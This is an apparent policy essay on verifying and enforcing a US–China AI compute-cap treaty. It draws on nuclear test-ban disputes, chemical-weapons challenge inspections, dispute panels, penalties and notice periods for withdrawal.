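To check a capability tier, inspectors have to run the model and confirm that it is the one the state really uses, not a weaker copy. The tests are unreliable even when a developer cooperates, and AI is changing faster than the methods for evaluating it, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. An inspection would therefore risk exposing the state's most valuable secrets, and its result would still be uncertain.

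Cankaya proposes a way to check a state's AI work without taking its secrets out of the building:

1. Devices on the data centre's cables record the traffic. The inspectors receive only hashes, short codes that don't reveal the data but no longer match if anyone alters it.
2. The state keeps the original data.
3. The inspectors later choose some records at random. The state loads the originals into a sealed room inside the data centre, where computers check them against the hashes.
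4. Three sets of computers run the same test. The state trusts one, the inspectors trust another, and a third party trusts the last. Both sides see the result only after a comparison of all three outputs.

The computers have to reproduce the original calculation exactly, which is difficult because chips can add numbers in different orders and round them differently. The state would therefore have to record details such as how many requests its chips processed together.

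Limiting how much information can leave the room protects a model's parameters better than it protects ideas. At one byte each, Osprey's trillion parameters would take about 250 years to leak through a channel that carries 1,000 bits per second. A one-page, 3,000-character description of a new training method would take 24 seconds. The room has to be almost perfectly sealed to protect ideas, and Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter.

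A pass or fail result reveals very little, but good testers adapt their questions to earlier answers, and each answer they see reveals more. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually do the testing, since the parties could erase the auditors' memory afterwards. The inspecting state also has secrets to protect, because a realistic test of cyberattack skills may contain attacks it would rather not reveal.

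Parts of this system have precedents. Researchers built a device called CIVET to analyse radiation from nuclear warheads and give inspectors only a yes-or-no result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests with Anthropic, but Anthropic took part willingly and, unlike a state, has no army to protect.

Arms control suggests that rivals would start with limits they can check from a distance. In early 1963, Washington and Moscow disagreed over how many on-site inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests should allow each year. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered up to three (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). That summer they agreed to ban tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, and left underground tests legal. Rival governments would probably accept a compute cap first for the same reason. They could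 add capability tests in sealed rooms when a state applies for a higher tier, because a state that wants permission has a reason to cooperate.

### Inspectors inside the laboratory

Some advocates of a slowdown think the search for leak-proof technology is a distraction. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies, with permission to read messages, code and computing records but not to change anything. Most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, and they save logs of their experiments. Inspectors could search this material with AI, question staff and examine the machines. They could then enforce detailed rules that a FLOP count can't cover, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work by themselves.

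The paper responds to the secrecy objection by arguing that the secrets leak anyway. Researchers change jobs and publish their work, and governments can bribe staff or break into networks. To find hidden projects, it proposes comparing chipmakers' sales records with the chips that inspectors have seen, then checking satellite images and electricity use. It also notes that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades.

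This is the most practical answer for companies, and it would reduce the 6 per cent error because inspectors could follow a suspicious job instead of relying on its label. But reading an AI company's code, unlike counting warheads, teaches inspectors how to build what they are inspecting. A country that believes it is ahead will care whether it loses some secrets to spies or hands over all of them. Another problem is that the proposal covers AI companies, and a defence ministry is far less likely than a company to let a rival read its messages.

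A treaty could avoid that confrontation by allowing large training runs only at declared civilian sites, where inspectors have full access. Military sites could run finished models but would have to be unsuitable for training large ones, for example because they lack the fast connections between chips that training normally needs. Inspectors could check this by examining the cables, without seeing what the computers were doing. Because developers are learning to train models over slower connections, the parties would have to review the permitted speeds regularly. The greatest weakness would still be chips hidden elsewhere.

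## Settling disputes and answering breaches between states

Sooner or later inspectors will report that a state has exceeded its tier, and the state will deny it. A company is subject to its regulator and the courts whether or not it agrees, but a state answers to an international court only if it has consented, and even then it may not obey. China had ratified the convention that provided for arbitration over its claims in the South China Sea, but it took no part in the case and rejected the 2016 ruling. The United States withdrew from a case that Nicaragua brought against it in the International Court of Justice, lost in 1986, and vetoed a UN resolution calling on it to comply.

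Any serious AI treaty would need both countries, so it shouldn't depend on rulings that the loser has to carry out. A panel's decision will have more effect if it changes what everyone else may do, for example by cancelling the loser's certificate or freeing other parties from their duties.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are optimistic that outsiders can verify and independently audit limits on frontier AI development, but someone still has to decide what an audit result means. Washington and Moscow argued for 14 years about how to interpret results for a single number.

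### The 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which forbade underground nuclear tests of more than 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) attributes the number to bargaining. The head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons. President Nixon offered 100 in Moscow, and Secretary of State Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 because the Defense Secretary would accept nothing lower. The limit did not apply until 1976, so both countries had almost two years to test larger warheads first. In 1976 each announced that it would observe the limit until ratification, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

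Each side estimated the size of the other's tests from the seismic waves they produced. American analysts had derived their formula for yield from wave size largely from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the waves' energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, sits on cold, solid rock that transmits the waves strongly, so a Soviet test looked larger than a Nevada test of the same yield. The Americans had known about this kind of error since the 1960s. When they applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska, it gave 300 kilotons.

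From 1976 the US Air Force reported Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed that the estimates needed a correction for geology, but they recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to make sure they never underestimated a Soviet test. The Reagan administration then publicly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as fact and objected that the treaty did not guarantee verification. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed the charges to yield estimates that neglected geology.

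*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, supported the second view. It found that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above 150 kilotons, but so did about as many American tests measured the same way. Two countries testing up to the limit would produce roughly this scatter. Van der Vink directed this study and co-wrote the later history, so the two aren't independent. But Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory with no interest in excusing Moscow, had also found the Soviet tests consistent with the limit.

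In 1988 the American and Soviet governments measured tests together. At the Nevada test, the Americans used their preferred method, which measures how the expanding blast crushes a cable in a hole beside the bomb. This method gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismographs, which American officials had dismissed as unreliable, gave 140. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits these joint experiments with making ratification possible. The two sides agreed on new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty came into force on 11 December.

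### How a cap works when the measurement is uncertain

A state can't exploit random error to cheat, because nobody can predict which way the error will fall. In the 1980s American officials put the uncertainty of their seismic estimates at a factor of two. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that, at that accuracy, a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of registering as 150 kilotons or below, and two such tests had one chance in 1,600 of both doing so. A state can exploit a systematic error it knows about, like the one from geology, because the error repeats every time. The nearest equivalent for AI is utilisation, which a state's engineers could secretly raise above the figure that inspectors assume.

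Calibration would reduce that error, as it did in 1988. Both sides would watch a training run with a known FLOP count and compare that count with the meter readings. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes building a data centre that both sides have verified. This would be a good place to develop the method, though inspectors would have to repeat the calibration at every large site. The host would have a reason to run the calibration slowly, so that inspectors credited its chips with less work per hour from then on. The inspectors should therefore bring their own software.

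Some error will remain, so the treaty has to specify how far above the cap an estimate must be before anyone acts on it. The Office of Technology Assessment compared this with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, where police ignore a radar reading of 58.7 but give a ticket above 65. By the same standard, only an estimate of 180 to 190 kilotons would indicate a likely breach. The two governments had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations about them.

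An AI treaty could use two lines in the same way. Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP and calibrated instruments are accurate to within a factor of 1.3 in 95 per cent of cases, the accuracy American officials claimed for the cable method.

| True size of the run | Chance that the estimate exceeds 1.3 × 10²⁶ | Chance that it exceeds 1.55 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ (legal) | 2.5% | 0.05% |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 50% | 9% |
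| 1.55 × 10²⁶ | 91% | 50% |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 99.9% | 97% |

If 20 honest runs a year finish exactly at the cap, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one exceeds the lower line and a 1 per cent chance that at least one exceeds the upper line. Crossing the lower line should therefore lead to a private question, and crossing the upper one to a formal finding. A state could train a model at 1.3 times the cap and usually escape a formal finding. The state would gain little from this when tiers are ten times apart, but the parties shouldn't set a cap just below a size they particularly fear.

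States should also write the required accuracy into the treaty, because governments change their minds about how much is enough. In 1974 American officials accepted an uncertainty that, by the conventions of the 1980s, was a factor of about 2.5, but they later insisted on 1.3. Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials who opposed a complete test ban were using the uncertainty to delay one. Both favoured a ban, but they quote a former Pentagon official who opposed one and described the same strategy. Daley expects domestic opponents of an AI agreement to do the same, using any remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance.

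A state can accuse another of a breach simply because it cannot verify compliance. In 1988 the head of the US arms control agency explained a charge of likely violations by saying that Washington could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. In 2019 an American intelligence chief suggested that Russia was secretly conducting very small nuclear tests. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* reports that when a journalist pressed him, he would say only that Russia had the "capability". Every country with enough chips has the capability to break a compute cap, so an accusation under the treaty should have to name a site, a period and an estimate of the compute used. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) includes avoiding worst-case thinking among the lessons that nuclear verification offers for AI.

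The nuclear dispute could run for 14 years without much harm because both countries had already tested their large warheads, so neither lost much by obeying. An AI cap, by contrast, would block projects that governments badly want, and the technology in question could be obsolete before even a one-year dispute was settled.

### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a much fuller procedure for settling doubts. A state can ask another to explain something suspicious and is entitled to an answer within ten days. It can also send the question through the treaty's 41-state executive council. If still unsatisfied after 60 days, it can ask for a special session of all the parties.

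The strongest power is the challenge inspection. Any party can demand one at any place on another party's territory, and the other party may not refuse. The council can stop it only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. The two states involved don't vote.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would ban nuclear explosions of every size, would require at least 30 of its council's 51 members to approve an inspection within 96 hours, the opposite of the chemical rule. The treaty has been open for signature since 1996 but is not in force, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) notes. The chemical rule suits an AI treaty better, because under the test ban rule a powerful state could probably persuade enough council members to abstain to block an inspection.

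Two details of challenge inspections would need to change for AI. The host can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country before letting them into the site, and it may log off its computers to protect its secrets. Traces of a nerve agent can survive that delay, but engineers can delete a model in minutes, and AI inspectors would need to examine the computers themselves. The duty to preserve records should begin the moment a request arrives, and the inspectors should be able to check those records against hashes they already hold.

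No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that requests one reveals some of its intelligence, invites a similar request in return, and is embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. After reports of chemical attacks in Syria, the head of the treaty's organisation set up a fact-finding mission in 2014 with Syria's agreement, so no government had to request a challenge inspection.

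States have used the milder right to ask questions. In October 2021, 45 countries asked Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Russia replied within days, mostly with questions of its own, and the exchange settled nothing. The Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) warns that the test ban's version of this right is similarly open to vexatious requests.

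An AI treaty should therefore require the technical body to open a routine investigation whenever an estimate passes the upper line, without waiting for one government to accuse another. Governments would keep the right of challenge for suspected hidden sites, where no instruments are in place to detect a breach.

### A rebuttal procedure for states

Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP and a state declares a run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 100,000 chips, but the technical body's instruments measure 1.6 × 10²⁶. The state says the instruments are wrong. The treaty could give the state the following timetable.

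| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The technical body sends the state its estimate, data and method; the state saves the model and pauses the run |
| 2 | The treaty's secretariat completes a panel of five |
| 10 | The state answers and opens its logs |
| 10 to 20 | Experts from both sides recalibrate the instruments and repeat part of the training |
| 30 | The panel decides, or extends the case once by 15 days |

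A state accused of exceeding a cap should have to show that its own count is probably right, since it holds the logs. The best argument against this comes from the Cold War dispute over nuclear test yields. The United States kept the exact figures in its yield formula secret, so Moscow would have had to disprove a calculation it couldn't see. The burden of proof should therefore fall on the accused state only if the technical body has published its method and both sides have calibrated the instruments. The standard should also be lower than the "manifestly" test in the EU's AI Act, because a wrong finding against a state could end the treaty. If the allegation concerns a hidden site, the accuser would still have to produce evidence first.

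A training run on 100,000 chips that continued through a 30-day case would add another 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as the whole cap, since at 40 per cent utilisation the chips perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. Pausing the run is fairly cheap because the developer can save the model and resume later. Idle chips would cost at most $144 million over those 30 days at $2 an hour each, and less if they did other, permitted work. Rivals could time their complaints to delay a project, so only the technical body should be able to trigger a pause, and a common fund should compensate the state if the finding was wrong. Compensation might make the technical body too cautious, but without it governments would be less willing to accept pauses.

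The accused state would name one member of the panel, the other parties would name another, and the secretariat would draw three neutral members by lot from a list agreed in advance. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which two hostile governments set up in 1981, has a similar mix, with three members from each side and three neutrals. A government is more likely to believe that someone on the panel understood its case if it chose one of the members. But members tend to vote for the government that chose them, which leaves the decision to the neutrals. It may be hard to find neutral AI experts whose countries don't depend on American or Chinese technology. A panel made up only of neutrals would be more impartial but harder for a great power to accept. No government should be able to block appointments. The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body,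 which stopped working in December 2019 because it had too few judges.

A thirty-day deadline is short for a technical dispute, and a state could try to use up the time by handing over millions of logs on the last day. The panel should be free to assume that late or missing records would have hurt the state's case. A longer deadline would produce better-reasoned decisions but would also lengthen the pause for a state that had done nothing wrong.

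If three votes on the five-member panel were always enough, a single neutral member could decide whether a nuclear power had broken the treaty, and that power might well ignore the result. If the panel had to be unanimous, the accused state's own member could veto every finding. As a compromise, three votes could continue the pause and order a full inspection, but a finding of breach would require four. If the accused state's member voted against, all three neutrals would have to vote for the finding. If illness or an abstention left the panel without a majority either way, the run would stay paused while a new, all-neutral panel decided within another 30 days. This might unfairly delay an innocent state by two or three months, but resuming the run would let any state with a friend on the panel finish its model.

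### Penalties that work on states

The Office of Technology Assessment compares treaty breaches to offenses that range from traffic tickets to felonies. Daley recommends that the parties agree in advance which breaches are significant and what the consequences of each will be. For a small overshoot, an automatic deduction from the state's next limit would be enough. When a country's fleet catches too much, EU fisheries law deducts the excess from a later quota, or up to double the excess in the worst cases. A state that trained a model at 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP under a cap of 10²⁶ might have a limit of 8 × 10²⁵ for its next one. The treaty would also have to require the state to delete the existing model or store it under joint guard, though inspectors could never be sure that no copy remained.

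Fines are harder to collect from a state than from a company. A regulator can take the money from a company's bank account, but a state has to choose to pay unless someone already holds its money. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal paid successful American claimants from a $1 billion security account, funded with Iranian assets that the United States had frozen. Iran later failed to keep the account at the agreed level, but thousands of claims had been settled by then. The parties to an AI treaty could each pay a deposit at the start, though no affordable sum would deter a government that expected a decisive military lead.

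Suspending a state's rights under a treaty is the closest international equivalent to excluding a company from a market. In April 2021 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took away Syria's vote after investigators concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons. The vote mattered little to Syria. An AI treaty could withhold things that states value more, such as chips, access to advanced models, and data centres. Losing these would matter to most countries but hardly at all to the United States, which supplies many of them. Threatening to withhold chips also wouldn't work against China if Washington already refuses to sell it the best ones.

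Governments turn to export controls more readily than to any other tool. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models was an export control, and Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, criticises Washington for relying on such blunt instruments when it has no proportionate remedies. Chip controls work slowly against a state because the chips it already owns keep running. Such controls also invite retaliation. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need, and within weeks China and the United States had suspended some of their newest restrictions.

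International law also allows countermeasures, in which an injured state stops performing one of its own duties to press the offender to comply. The response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. If one country trains a model above the cap, the obvious countermeasure is for its rival to train one too, but that can't be undone and leaves the world with two dangerous models. The treaty should rule out that response while the panel is sitting and instead offer trade measures, tighter inspections and a lower cap for the offender.

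### Leaving the treaty

Nearly every arms control treaty lets a state leave if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company relax its own commitments if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Both provisions make restraint easier to promise, because nobody has to stay bound while others cheat, but they leave the judgement to the party that wants to be free. The main difference is that a state usually has to give notice before it leaves, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months.

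The end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows what can happen when states dispute a breach and no third party can judge the facts. On 4 December 2018, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the United States declared a Russian cruise missile a material breach and gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. Russia denied that the missile exceeded the range limit and made accusations of its own. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so no neutral body could examine the missile. The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019, Russia followed, and the treaty ended that August.

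Notice periods can also fail. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it argued that only one day of the notice period remained. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Notice of withdrawal matters even more for AI. A state with a million chips running at 40 per cent utilisation could pass 10²⁶ FLOP within three days of leaving the agreement. It could prepare the data and code beforehand without breaking any rule, so other states would get almost no warning beyond the notice period.

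A year's notice before leaving the treaty would give the other states time to negotiate or prepare. The leaving state's certificates should lapse on the day it gives notice, so that it can't train larger models with the treaty's permission before it leaves. But a year is too long for an honest state whose rival is already cheating, so if the panel has found a serious breach, the others should be able to leave after 30 days. This gives states a reason to use the panel before leaving, and it is stricter than the companies' clauses because the panel has to confirm that the rival has defected. A government that is sure of its own intelligence reports may still refuse to wait for the panel, and the treaty can't prevent that.

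### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but they have not published any cap. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that after a summit in September, Washington announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account mentioned keeping AI under human control. The US Treasury Secretary said they had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included that.

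An incident channel could become the private first stage of the procedure above, in which one side asks about a suspicious reading before anyone makes an accusation. Both sides would need a duty to reply. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The ten-day rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention would be a reasonable model for questions about training runs, but questions about an AI agent that is attacking the other country's networks would need a much shorter limit.

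A panel can't rule on whether a state has breached guardrails that don't specify a number. Daley's hypothetical US–Chinese agreement would be a more modest start than a cap. Each country would declare training runs above a certain size and allow them to be monitored, but could make them as large as it liked. Disputes would then be about whether a declaration was accurate, and a government that lost one wouldn't have to give up its project. Both sides would learn how well their monitoring instruments work before much depended on the results.

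They could start measuring even sooner. Panda proposes an exchange between American and Chinese verification experts, whose first project could be a calibration run at one data centre in each country. Washington and Moscow held their joint nuclear tests two years before their treaty came into force, while one was still accusing the other of breaking it.
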